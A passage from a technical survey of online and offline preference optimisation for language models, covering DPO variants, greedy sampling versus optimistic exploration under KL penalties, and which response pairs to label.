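Reaching an error of ε using the reference model's responses takes a number of labels proportional to C(R)/ε² in the worst case. Online DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε). High precision still requires many labels, but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the 1/ε² term. The first batch must still be large enough to make up for that poor coverage, which is why lower bounds for passive exploration can remain high.

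The same calculation suggests varying the batch size. The batch size needed to reduce the error by a fixed factor is proportional to C(r)/r². In the example, C(r)/r² is 186 at r = 4, 7 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1. Large batches are therefore most useful at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the remaining error is small.

Developers cannot use the theorem to decide how large those batches should be, because its constant A is too large. With ten features, β = 0.1 and R = 10, A is about 28 million even under favourable assumptions. The theory also does not explain why shuffling the online data was harmful. In this simplified setting the DPO loss is convex, so its minimum does not depend on the order of the pairs. The harm must have another cause, probably the way neural networks train.

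Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat, using a reward model to label the comparisons. Three passes of offline DPO raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 41.3%. Online DPO scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds, so it overtook the offline model only after the comparisons were refreshed. With a loss that fits the reward model's predicted preference probabilities instead of single labels, the gap was larger, with scores of 36.5% offline and 44.0% online.

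In a summarisation experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO improved steadily over five rounds, while the offline version stopped improving early and then declined. Both versions made five training passes, but the offline version reused the first round's pairs while the online version received new pairs in every round. The online version therefore had more labels, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of its advantage came from fresher responses and how much came from more data.

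### A larger test, and the effect of length

Xiong and colleagues kept the number of labels equal in their 3-billion-parameter experiment, and fresh labels produced only slightly higher rewards than multi-step rejection sampling. This is the most direct evidence on correcting reward errors, and it suggests a modest benefit, at least with a simulated labeller.

Their 7-billion-parameter experiment tested the full online method. It started from Zephyr-SFT-beta, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on 200,000 ChatGPT conversations, and used prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model UltraRM again supplied the preferences. The team generated responses with best-of-eight sampling to increase the contrast within pairs. They ran three rounds, each time training for two passes over all the pairs collected so far.

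In the second round, the online model overtook both offline DPO and RAFT, which trains the model to imitate the best-of-n responses. After the third, it won 30.49% of comparisons with GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2, but its length-controlled win rate was 24.17%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that UltraRM may give longer answers higher scores, in which case each round would reward the model for writing more.

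The length-controlled score still rose with each round, so longer answers do not explain all of the improvement. But the experiment does not isolate the value of fresh responses. The offline baseline was an existing Zephyr model trained on UltraFeedback's stored pairs, which other models had written, so the two methods differed in their responses, labels and sampling procedure. The team later reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.79%, but with a stronger reward model and better prompts.

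### When stored comparisons remain competitive

Offline data are most useful when the starting model already produces good responses fairly often and the stored pairs resemble its own output. They are also useful when generating new responses takes a lot of time or compute, as with agents that search the web over many steps.

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such agents can do without online reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 recorded searches, sampled several attempts at each task from the resulting model, and used a language model to score them. They then trained the model with DPO on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. These pairs were fresh when DPO training began, but the team never regenerated them.

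On BrowseComp-ZH, a benchmark of difficult Chinese web-search questions, OffSeeker scored 24.2 after fine-tuning alone and 26.6 after DPO. WebSailor-32B, a larger agent trained partly online, scored 25.5, but WebExplorer-8B, which is close to OffSeeker in size and was trained online, scored 31.8. Across six benchmarks, OffSeeker and WebExplorer each did better on three.

These agents differ in their data and tools, so we can learn little about online training itself by comparing them. Zhou and colleagues list results for the same agent before and after reinforcement learning, which are more informative but mixed. On BrowseComp-ZH, WebSailor-v2 improved from 28.3 to 44.1, whereas DeepDive-9B fell from 15.7 to 15.1.

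Cost may determine whether smaller groups train online or offline. In a trial by Zhou and colleagues, 50 steps of online training cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Training on the stored attempts added no search fees.

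## When is sampling from the current model enough exploration?

In online DPO, annotators will almost never see a good response that the current policy almost never produces. Xie and colleagues argue that this makes deliberate exploration necessary. Other theorists have proved that ordinary sampling is enough if the KL penalty is strong. The theorems don't contradict each other, so the disagreement is mostly about which theorems' conditions are closer to those of real training.

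### A problem on which online DPO fails

Xie and colleagues make their case with a very small problem that has a single prompt and two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, they prove that some reference policy keeps online DPO at least 1/8 short of the best value of the objective, with a fixed positive probability, for as long as

T ≤ ½ · exp(1/(8β)),

where T is the number of rounds. That is only about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but about 260 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

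Suppose the better response is extremely rare under the reference. For example, let β be 0.01, and let the reference produce an excellent response, with reward 1, with probability exp(−12.5), or about once in 268,000 draws. Otherwise it produces the usual response, which has reward 0, so it scores almost zero. The optimal policy produces the excellent response almost every time and scores 0.875, which is the reward of 1 minus a KL penalty of 0.125.

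Each round draws two responses, so 134,000 rounds make 268,000 draws, and the chance that none of them is excellent is about 37%. Until the excellent response appears, every pair compares the usual response with itself. The DPO loss on such a pair is log 2 for every policy, so the policy stays at the reference.

Offline DPO and iterative DPO also fail on this problem. Online DPO fails even though it samples from its current policy, because the reference policy covers the best response poorly. Xie and colleagues stress that this cause differs from the one behind the usual gap between offline and online training.

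A learner that deliberately compared the two responses would need only about eleven labels to identify the better one with 95% confidence. Xie and colleagues use coverability to measure how much such deliberate data collection could help. Like ordinary coverage, it is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any available policy and its probability in the data, but it assumes the best possible data distribution instead of the reference. The ratio is at most 2 if each of the two responses makes up half the data, but it can reach about 268,000 if the data come from the reference. Their algorithm, XPO, adds an optimistic bonus to DPO, and its guarantee depends on coverability and has no exp(1/β) factor.

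The example unusually favours deliberate exploration because it has only one untried response. If there were a million unrelated rare responses and only one was excellent, coverability could be as high as a million, and a learner with no other information would have to try about half of them on average. Deliberate exploration saves many labels only if there are few untried responses or if trying one provides information about others.

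### How the KL penalty keeps a learner exploring

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study an algorithm with no exploration bonus. In each round it draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, obtains a label, refits the reward model to all the data, and adopts the Gibbs policy for the new estimate. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimated reward without adjustment, although the policy itself is still random.

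Their analysis relies on the fact that, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most exp(1/β) relative to the reference model. At β = 1, a learner that wrongly estimates a response's reward as 0 therefore still produces it at least 37% as often as the reference model does, so new labels can correct the mistake. In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner that acts only on its estimates may underestimate a good action and never try it again.

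The penalty also reduces the regret from small errors in the estimated rewards. Without it, a tiny error can switch the learner from the best action to another, and in the worst case regret grows at least as fast as √T. With it, the learner uses a Gibbs policy, which changes smoothly with the reward. Because the objective is also flat around its maximum, the shortfall in each round is proportional to the square of the error. The squared error shrinks roughly like 1/t after t comparisons, so the total regret over T rounds grows roughly like log T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

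Zhao and colleagues had already proved logarithmic regret in 2025 for an algorithm with an optimistic bonus. Wu and colleagues show that greedy sampling achieves it too, with a bound proportional to

exp(1/β) · d · log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is the eluder dimension.

They also ran simulations with six responses and a linear reward with five features. Greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimism. But these simulations used only β = 1, where the penalty guarantees a lot of exploration.

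### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension measures how long a learner can keep meeting queries about which its earlier data provide little information. For a query made in round t, let U_t be the largest disagreement between two candidate reward functions about that query, divided by

√(λ + the sum of their squared disagreements on earlier queries),

where λ is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension is the largest value that Σₜ min(1, U_t²) can reach over any sequence of T queries.

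Suppose a learner can ask for direct ratings of 100 responses whose rewards are unrelated and lie between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the first rating of a response adds 1 to the sum, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. Spreading 5,000 ratings evenly over the responses gives a total of about 450. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, the total depends on the number of features and grows only logarithmically with T, however many responses there are. For richer classes of reward functions, the dimension can be large, which makes the bound of Wu and colleagues weak.

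### A proof that avoids it

Wang and colleagues remove the eluder dimension from the guarantee. Their regret bound for greedy sampling is proportional to

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ).

They prove it first for direct ratings, in three steps.

1. They show that the shortfall in round t is at most S_t/β, where S_t is the average squared error of the estimated reward. The average runs over the responses of a Gibbs policy for some mixture of the estimated and true rewards.
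2. A standard statistical argument shows that the estimate has small errors on past data: its average squared errors under all the earlier sampling policies add up to at most 72 · log(2NT³/δ). Any two Gibbs policies differ in the probability of a response by a factor of at most exp(2/β). The error S_t is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the average error under the earlier policies, which gives S_t ≤ 72 · exp(2/β) · log(2NT³/δ)/(t − 1).
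3. Summing 1/(t − 1) over the rounds gives at most 1 + log T.

For Bradley–Terry comparisons, they prove a bound of the same form for the algorithm of Wu and colleagues.

The second step doesn't use the fact that the policy improves during training. If every rated response came from the reference, the same argument would bound the learned policy's shortfall with the smaller factor exp(1/β). So the theorem shows that a strong penalty keeps all the policies similar enough that any of them can supply useful data, but not that the current policy is a better source of data than the reference.

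### Why the two results agree

The guarantee for greedy sampling and the example in which online DPO fails both depend exponentially on 1/β.

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail, by the theorem | Factor exp(2/β) in the greedy bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | theorem does not apply | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | theorem does not apply | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 0.05 | 6 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ |

Logarithmic regret describes the case where β is fixed and T is very large. In the two-response example, regret grows by 0.875 every round until the excellent response appears, and it grows slowly only later. The greedy bound still holds because its constant is far larger than the regret from the early rounds.

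The gap between the two columns is very large, partly because the failure can last longer than in the theorem. If the excellent response has probability exp(−7/(8β)) instead of exp(−1/(8β)), the optimal policy is still at least about 1/8 better than the reference, and online DPO can miss the response for ½ · exp(7/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.1, a common setting, that is about 3,200 rounds, and the reference produces the response about once in 6,300 draws.

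The KL-regularised problem does not inherently require exponentially many samples. For learning from ratings, *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proves that the number of samples must grow at least in proportion to 1/(βε) when the target shortfall ε is small. It also gives a two-stage sampling method that needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of D²/β² and 1/(βε), where D measures how poorly the reference covers other policies. The coverage term, D²/β², does not grow as ε shrinks, but it can still be prohibitively large if the reference almost never produces the best response.

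### Comparing greedy sampling with optimism

Wang and colleagues compare their bound with the one that Zhao and colleagues proved for optimism, which is proportional to (1/β) · d · log(NT/δ). Ignoring constants, the greedy bound is smaller when

exp(2/β) · log T < d.

With 5,000 rounds and an eluder dimension of 1,000, the two bounds cross near β = 0.42. At β = 0.1, the greedy bound would be the smaller of the two only if the eluder dimension exceeded four billion.

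This calculation compares guarantees, and a method with a weaker guarantee may still perform better in practice. The constants are also large. At β = 1, with five candidate reward functions, 5,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the full greedy bound is about 156,000, although regret in this setting cannot exceed 5,000.

Wang and colleagues therefore tested both methods on a synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds, repeated this ten times, and varied β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret when the penalty was strong or moderate. As the penalty weakened, greedy sampling could get stuck on poor responses, and optimism eventually did better.

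The test supports the prediction that the better method depends on β, but we can't use it to find the value of β at which the better method changes for language models. The test used direct ratings instead of comparisons, and it had only nine combinations of prompt and response, all of which a learner can easily try.

### If only the top response matters

These bounds measure how quickly a learner recovers the whole Gibbs policy, including the probabilities of mediocre responses. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) argues that users often need only the response with the highest reward-model score. Kang proves that, measured by that response alone, the total regret of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. When all the comparisons come from the reference policy, the expected shortfall decreases exponentially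 with the number of comparisons.

The proof assumes that, under every candidate reward function, each prompt has a single best response whose reward exceeds that of every other response by at least a fixed margin. A reward function that ranks the wrong response first must therefore differ noticeably from the true one, so the probability that it still fits the data best shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. The sum of these probabilities is therefore finite.

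However, a finite total can still be very large. The two-response example has a margin of 1 and satisfies Kang's assumptions, but a learner that wrongly guesses that the untried response is worse can still make over 100,000 mistakes before seeing it. The margin is also a strong assumption for text, since moving a comma rarely changes a response's quality much. The assumption is more plausible if near-identical responses count as one.

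### Other penalties

Wu and colleagues, who analysed greedy sampling, studied penalties other than reverse KL in a 2026 paper. They prove logarithmic regret for a broad family of penalties, but their algorithm uses an optimistic bonus. A constant in the bound depends on the penalty. It is 1 for reverse KL, less than 1 for the mixture of KL and chi-squared used in χPO, and at least 1 for forward KL. They don't prove a bound for greedy sampling in this wider setting, but it was competitive in their simulations with ten responses.

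They propose a second algorithm, which samples responses according to how strongly an error in the estimated reward would change their probabilities. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a function h of the reward, so the derivative of h measures this sensitivity. For reverse KL, h is an exponential function, which is proportional to its own derivative, so sampling by sensitivity is the same as sampling from the current policy. This helps explain why greedy sampling works well with this penalty. For the mixture of KL and chi-squared, sensitivity levels off for responses that the policy has already made much more likely, so the sampling distribution stays closer to the reference.

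In the simulations, this algorithm did better than optimism. Its guarantee applies only in the limit of many rounds, when the estimated reward is already close to the true reward, so the guarantee doesn't show how quickly the algorithm would find a very rare response.

### Where does real training lie?

The theorems mostly assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the relevant quantity in practice is the range of rewards divided by β. In the 3-billion-parameter experiment by Xiong and colleagues, the hybrid method improved the average gold reward by 24 times β, and exp(24) is about 26 billion. At that scale, the worst-case guarantee for greedy sampling is useless.

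But the worst case requires a response that is both extremely rare and good enough to be worth finding. The Gibbs formula gives a rough test of whether such a response could exist. Suppose a response has probability p under the reference and its reward is Δ higher than the usual response's. The optimal policy then produces it more often than the usual response if p · exp(Δ/β) is greater than about 1. A set of n comparisons from the reference contains 2n draws, so the response appears at least once on average if p is greater than 1/(2n). Ordinary sampling should therefore find every response that the optimal policy favours over the usual one, as long as no response's reward advantage exceeds β · log(2n).

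For 50,000 comparisons, the limits are as follows.

| β | Largest advantage for which sampling suffices | How often annotators would prefer such a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.12 | 53% |

At β = 1, ordinary sampling is enough for almost any realistic difference in quality. At β = 0.01, sampling could miss responses that are only slightly better than a typical one. The common setting of 0.1 lies in between, since a good response can easily win more than 76% of comparisons with a typical one.

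Sampling can still work when the limit is exceeded, because a much better response need not be rare. The hybrid method of Xiong and colleagues improved the average reward by 2.4, twice the limit for β = 0.1, without an exploration bonus. Training also makes moderately good responses more common, so better variants of them may appear often enough to label. But a single appearance is usually not enough to learn a response's value, unless the reward model can combine it with evidence from other prompts.

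The quality of the starting model may therefore matter more than β. If the developer wants clearer explanations, and the model already gives a clear one in 1% of its attempts, 50,000 pairwise comparisons will contain about 1,000 clear explanations. If the developer instead wants a proof that the model finds once in ten billion attempts, the same number of comparisons will almost certainly contain none. Xie and colleagues have this second kind of goal in mind when they argue that deliberate exploration could lead to new capabilities.

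Poor coverage also increases computation. In the two-response example at β = 0.01, a developer could generate about 268,000 responses without labelling them, discard the duplicates, and send the one unusual response for comparison. This requires very few labels but many samples. Generating that many is practical for short answers but not for agents that take half an hour per attempt, and no developer could generate enough to find a proof that appears once in ten billion attempts.

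An exploration bonus in the training loss can avoid this search by raising the probability of responses the model rarely produces. But Xie and colleagues' guarantee bounds only the number of comparisons and assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss. That loss is generally non-convex, so training may not find its minimum, and they expect minimising it to become harder as β approaches zero, where ordinary sampling is also least reliable.

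## Which two responses should be compared?

Finding a new response helps only if the label shows how good it is. Annotators compare each new response with another one, and choosing the other response badly can make the label almost useless.

### How much one label reveals

If annotators prefer the first response with probability p, the label has variance p(1 − p). Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the rate at which p changes with the difference in rewards. The variance is 0.25 when the rewards are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2, and about 0.007 when they differ by 5.

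Suppose a model has two good answers with rewards 5 and 4.5, and the reference policy's usual answer has reward 0. Annotators who compare the two good answers prefer the better one 62% of the time, so about 63 labels are enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. If they instead compare each good answer with the usual one, the win rates are 99.3% and 98.9%, and detecting the difference between the two good answers takes about 7,600 labels.

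A close contest isn't automatically informative, however. With a linear reward, each label adds

p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

to the information about the weights, where z is the difference between the two responses' features. Two identical responses have equal rewards, but z is zero, so the label is pure noise. A larger difference in features provides more information until the result becomes too predictable. If two answers differ only in humour, and the learner wants to know how much humour is worth, the most informative pair has a reward gap of about 2.4. Annotators then prefer the better answer 92% of the time.

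### A main policy and an enhancer

In the asymmetric scheme of Xiong and colleagues, the main policy π₁ exploits and the enhancer explores. Let U(π, π₁) be the elliptical uncertainty of the difference between the two policies' average features. The enhancer is the policy with the largest U among those that satisfy

β · KL(π ‖ π₁) ≤ c · U(π, π₁),

where c is the constant that bounds the overall error in the estimated reward. The enhancer may therefore move further from the main policy in directions where it would learn more. Suppose c = 1 and β = 0.1, and one unit of humour has an uncertainty of 0.5 while one unit of detail has 0.1. An enhancer whose answers are one unit funnier may then have a KL divergence of up to 5 from the main policy, but one whose answers are one unit more detailed may have a divergence of only 1.

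With high probability, this limit does not exclude the optimal policy π*. By the earlier decomposition, the main policy's shortfall equals its reward errors minus β · KL(π* ‖ π₁). The shortfall can't be negative, so the KL term is at most the reward errors, which are at most c · U(π*, π₁) with high probability. Since π* is then among the candidates, the enhancer's uncertainty is at least U(π*, π₁), and the main policy's shortfall is at most c times the enhancer's uncertainty.

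Since only a limited number of comparisons can be highly uncertain, at least one main policy is within about ε of the optimum after roughly d log d rounds, where d is the number of features. The total number of labels is proportional, apart from logarithms, to

d²/(γ²ε²), where γ = 1/(2 + exp(B) + exp(−B))

and B bounds the size of the reward weights. The guarantee needs no stored data, but the developer must use a validation set to find out which round produced the good policy. It also deteriorates quickly as rewards grow, because γ is the label variance at a reward gap of B. The factor 1/γ² is 26 at B = 1 and about 22,600 at B = 5.

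If the stored data cover the difference between the reference and the optimal policy, Xiong and colleagues use the reference as the second policy. Otherwise they need the enhancer, which Wu and colleagues call computationally heavy and difficult to implement.

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) pairs the enhancer with the previous round's policy and drops the KL limit. For a target without a KL penalty, the regret over K rounds is at most proportional to κd√K, up to logarithmic factors. κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 150 for reward gaps of up to 5, so this bound is also exponential in the reward range.

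### Simpler rules

Developers mostly use rules that are easier to run.

| Rule | What it tends to compare | Theoretical support |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | Responses of similar quality, sometimes near-copies | A bound that needs a large first batch |
| Current policy against the reference | New behaviour against old, with increasingly predictable results | Bounds that need good stored data or grow exponentially in 1/β |
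| Best against worst of n | Responses that a reward model already separates | No guarantee on the number of labels |
| Different checkpoints or temperatures | Whatever the two versions happen to do differently | None |
| Favourites of two posterior samples | Responses that the data cannot yet rank | A bound for a related method |

Xiong and colleagues describe several of these as rough substitutes for the enhancer. Anthropic paired versions of Claude from different training steps, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. Both methods make the two responses differ, but neither targets differences where the reward model is uncertain.

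Comparing the best and worst of n responses is a poor use of human labels if the reward model is already fairly accurate. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best and worst of eight responses differ by 2.8 on average, and annotators would agree with the reward model's ranking about 94% of the time. This choice of pair makes more sense when the reward model supplies the labels instead of annotators, because clear contrasts are then more useful for training than new information.

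A posterior sample is a reward function drawn at random from those still plausible given the data. Suppose a familiar answer has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and a new one has an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5. Two independent draws then give the higher reward to different answers 40% of the time, and the rule compares them. If further labels reduce the new answer's standard error to 0.1 without changing its estimate, this falls to 3%. The rule therefore rarely tests a response once the data show that it is very likely worse.

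Acting on such random draws is called Thompson sampling. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) applies it to online preference learning. The randomised algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues works similarly, with one draw per round. For a large language model, a developer would have to approximate the draws, for example by picking members of an ensemble.

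### What experiments show about the rules

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, tested whether the reference model's responses are good ones to compare with the policy's. They ran iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, drawing either both responses from the latest policy or one from the latest policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the version trained on pairs from the latest policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, and the version trained on mixed pairs did so 89.4% of the time. Their average rewards were much further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63 respectively. (The published table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts the accompanying text and the paper's main results.) Chen and colleagues conclude that the mixed-pair version learned to beat the starting model and then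 almost stopped improving.

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) compared four rules over three rounds of training. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each final policy beat the reference, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference | 73.3 | 79.0 |
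| Both from the current policy | 78.3 | 83.5 |
| Current policy and reference | 78.7 | 82.1 |
| Mixed rule of Shi and colleagues | 80.7 | 84.4 |

On Iterative-Prompt, pairing with the reference did better than pairing two current samples in the second round (80.3% to 77.5%) and fell behind only in the third. This is consistent with the reference becoming a less useful comparison as the policy improves. The mixed rule's advantage on that dataset is smaller than the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show which rule's results people would prefer.

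The mixed rule combines ordinary pairs from the current policy with pairs that contrast more strongly. In a contrasting pair, one response comes from a policy that exaggerates the current policy's departure from the reference, and the other from a policy between the current policy and the reference. A theorem about the speed of gradient descent motivates the rule. With uniformly drawn pairs, the error in DPO's implicit reward differences after T updates is at most 0.588^T. With an idealised mixed rule, it is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1). The uniform bound falls below one in a million after 27 updates, and the mixed bound after five.

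DPO corrects errors slowly on one-sided pairs, because the correction is proportional to p(1 − p). The mixed rule compensates by drawing such pairs more often. This need not contradict the advice to avoid predictable comparisons, because the theorem assumes exact gradients and so counts updates instead of labels. It also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, where the most one-sided pair needs only 27% more weight than an even one. Shi and colleagues prove that, with noisy gradients, the mixed rule quickly reaches an error proportional to the noise, but they leave open whether uniform sampling does worse.

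### Removing the exponential dependence on reward range

Xie and colleagues had asked whether any online method could avoid needing a number of labels that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The exponential factor comes from converting an error in the win probability p into an error in the reward, which means dividing by p(1 − p). At a reward gap of 5, an error of 0.001 in the win probability corresponds to an error of 0.15 in the reward.

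Chen and colleagues avoid this with SE-POPO, which replaces the opponent as the policy improves.

1. Fix an opponent, which is initially the reference policy.
2. For T rounds, compare responses from the current policy with the opponent's. After each label, refit the policy with a bonus for a high plausible win rate against the opponent.
3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent and start again. The number of stages is about R, the width of the reward range.

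Suppose the best response has a reward 5 above the first opponent's, and each stage finds a response whose win rate against the current opponent is within 0.1 of the best possible. In the first stage, the best response would win 99.3% of the time, so the response found wins at least 89.3% and has a reward at least 2.1 above the opponent's. If each response found becomes the next opponent, the second and third stages raise this lead over the first opponent to at least 3.8 and 4.5. With the first opponent throughout, getting within 0.5 of the best reward would require estimating win rates to within 0.004. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so this would take over 500 times as many labels as one stage.

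The conversion is safe once the opponent is good. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is no more than 1 above the opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R times its shortfall in win rate. They use this to show that SE-POPO needs a number of labels proportional, apart from logarithms, to

d · R⁷ · log N/ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. R⁷ is still a steep price. Ignoring constants, it is smaller than exp(2R) only when R exceeds about 6.6, and smaller than exp(R) only when R exceeds about 21.5. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, so it does not cover a fixed β such as 0.1. Its main version assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, an assumption that Chen and colleagues relax in an appendix.

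### Optimism can choose the wrong comparison

An optimistic learner favours responses whose rewards could be high, but it may still choose the wrong responses to compare them with. Li and Yan first examine Cen and colleagues' VPO, which adds an optimistic bonus when fitting the reward and draws both responses from the resulting policy. Because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, VPO measures the bonus relative to a fixed calibration policy.

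Suppose there are three responses, with rewards 1, 0 and 0. The reference produces them equally often, and the calibration policy produces the best one more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair does not include the best response. VPO's optimistic estimate then puts the two poor responses far above the calibration policy's favourite. If rewards can be at most 1 and β is 0.1, the new policy produces the best response with probability at most 1 in 22,000. It keeps comparing the two poor responses with each other, when the comparisons needed are with the best one. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the shortfall stays above 0.5 for up to 11,000 rounds.

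The proof is sound, but the example is somewhat artificial because the calibration policy already favours the best response. Drawing the second response from that policy would quickly solve the problem. The optimistic methods XPO and SELM do something similar by using the reference as both the calibration policy and the opponent.

Li and Yan's second example shows how this can fail too. The reference nearly always gives a response with reward 0. Two other responses, with rewards of 10 and 8, each appear once in 10,000 draws. Both beat the usual response almost every time, so an optimistic learner gives them the same score and produces them equally often. At β = 0.1, this leaves it about 0.93 short of the optimum.

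One step of the published proof uses the wrong reward for the second-best response. A direct calculation with the stated rewards still gives at least a 2% chance that 10,000 labels contain nothing to distinguish the two good responses. Even a typical run would contain only a handful of useful labels. Comparing the two good responses directly would quickly show which is better, since annotators prefer the better one 88% of the time.

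The remedy is to compare the current policy with the previous one and to update the calibration policy in every round. Once both policies favour the good responses, they often produce the decisive pair. Li and Yan prove that the regret over T rounds then grows like

κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the number of responses, the reward range and log T. A separate term allows for differences in how strongly people prefer some responses. Here κ measures how much rarer a strongly preferred response can be under the reference than a worse one. At κ = 10,000 and β = 0.1, the factor κ^β is only 2.5, and the exponent of T is 0.52.

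This bound has no exponential factor, but it grows faster with T than the logarithmic bounds for greedy sampling. Li and Yan conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable. Their analysis covers a single prompt with a list of unrelated responses, and the bound grows at least with the square of the list's length, so it can't usefully estimate how many labels real text would need. They report no experiments. The practical suggestion to use a recent policy as the opponent is consistent with SE-POPO and with the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

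### Choosing the prompt as well

Most projects choose prompts at random and decide only which responses to compare. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove that choosing prompts at random can leave a learner with a badly wrong reward estimate. In their example, all prompts but one test the same direction in feature space. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, there is at least a 90% chance that no label comes from the unusual prompt and every label favours the better response. The fitted reward then ranks the two responses to the unusual prompt wrongly, and choosing the one it ranks higher loses 6.9 in reward.

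Das and colleagues measure this loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, it is only 0.007, so random selection does almost no harm under the usual objective. The result matters more if the rare prompts are important, for example if they are about medical emergencies.

Das and colleagues' algorithm, Active Preference Optimization, finds the most uncertain pair of responses for each prompt, then requests a label for the most uncertain of these pairs. It weights each past comparison by an estimate of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one response is preferred to the other, so comparisons with predictable labels get little weight. With a linear reward, the shortfall in reward on the worst prompt decreases like 1/√T, where T is the number of labelled comparisons. The bound still depends on a factor that can be exponential in the reward range, but only through its square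 root, which improves on earlier work.

The algorithm does not apply the same weight to the new pair, so it can choose a comparison whose result is nearly certain. Suppose a pair that tests humour has an uncertainty of 0.5 and an expected reward gap of 5, while a pair that tests detail has an uncertainty of 0.1 and an expected gap of 0. The algorithm chooses the humour pair because its uncertainty is higher. A D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix, would choose the detail pair because it increases the determinant by 0.25%, compared with 0.17% for the humour pair. According to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), several recent papers adapt D-optimal designs to preference collection, including one that also models the annotators' expertise.

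Das and colleagues compare their method with three others. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023), Mehta and colleagues choose the prompt and one response actively but draw the other response at random. They prove a guarantee relative to the response that wins most often against random opponents, under a linearity assumption that generally conflicts with Bradley–Terry. Ji and colleagues (2024) choose responses similarly but draw prompts at random. Muldrew and colleagues (2024) choose both prompts and responses by how uncertain the model is when generating text, a heuristic without a rigorous guarantee. A model can be unsure how to word an answer even when annotators would like every version equally, and labels on such pairs would provide very little information.

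## How do optimistic bonuses push a model towards untried responses?

An optimistic learner treats each uncertain response as about as good as the data allow. In the earlier example, the familiar answer has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and the new one has an estimate of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.5. Adding one standard error to each estimate gives upper bounds of 0.6 and 0.7, so the learner favours the new answer. As Xie and colleagues explain, the learner gets a high reward if its optimism is right and useful information if it is wrong. If further labels leave the new answer's estimate at 0.2 but cut its standard error to 0.1, its upper bound falls to 0.3 and the learner returns to the familiar answer.

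With a KL penalty, the learner computes the Gibbs policy for the upper bounds, so a bonus of b multiplies a response's weight by exp(b/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference gives both answers equally often. The plain estimates make the familiar answer 20 times as likely as the new one, while the upper bounds make the new one 2.7 times as likely as the familiar one. Very rare responses need larger bonuses. If the reference gives a response once in a million draws, a bonus of 0.5 raises its frequency only to about once in 6,700. It needs a bonus of about 1.4 to become as common as a typical answer with the same estimated reward.

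This calculation needs standard errors, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network. In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) therefore look for a way to be optimistic without them. Other papers attribute their method, VPO, to Cen and colleagues.

### Adding the best achievable value to the reward fit

An ordinary reward model minimises ℓ(r), the negative log-likelihood of the labels. VPO instead minimises

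ℓ(r) − α · J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy could reach if r were the true reward. When two reward functions fit the labels equally well, VPO chooses the one under which more is achievable. The weight α sets how much fit it will give up for a higher value. The labels take the place of a confidence interval, because a wildly optimistic reward function loses more in fit than it gains in value.

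As it stands, this objective has no minimum. Adding a constant c to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged but raises J* by c, so the loss can fall without limit. Mei and colleagues remove this freedom by choosing a fixed calibration policy and requiring its responses to have an average reward of zero:

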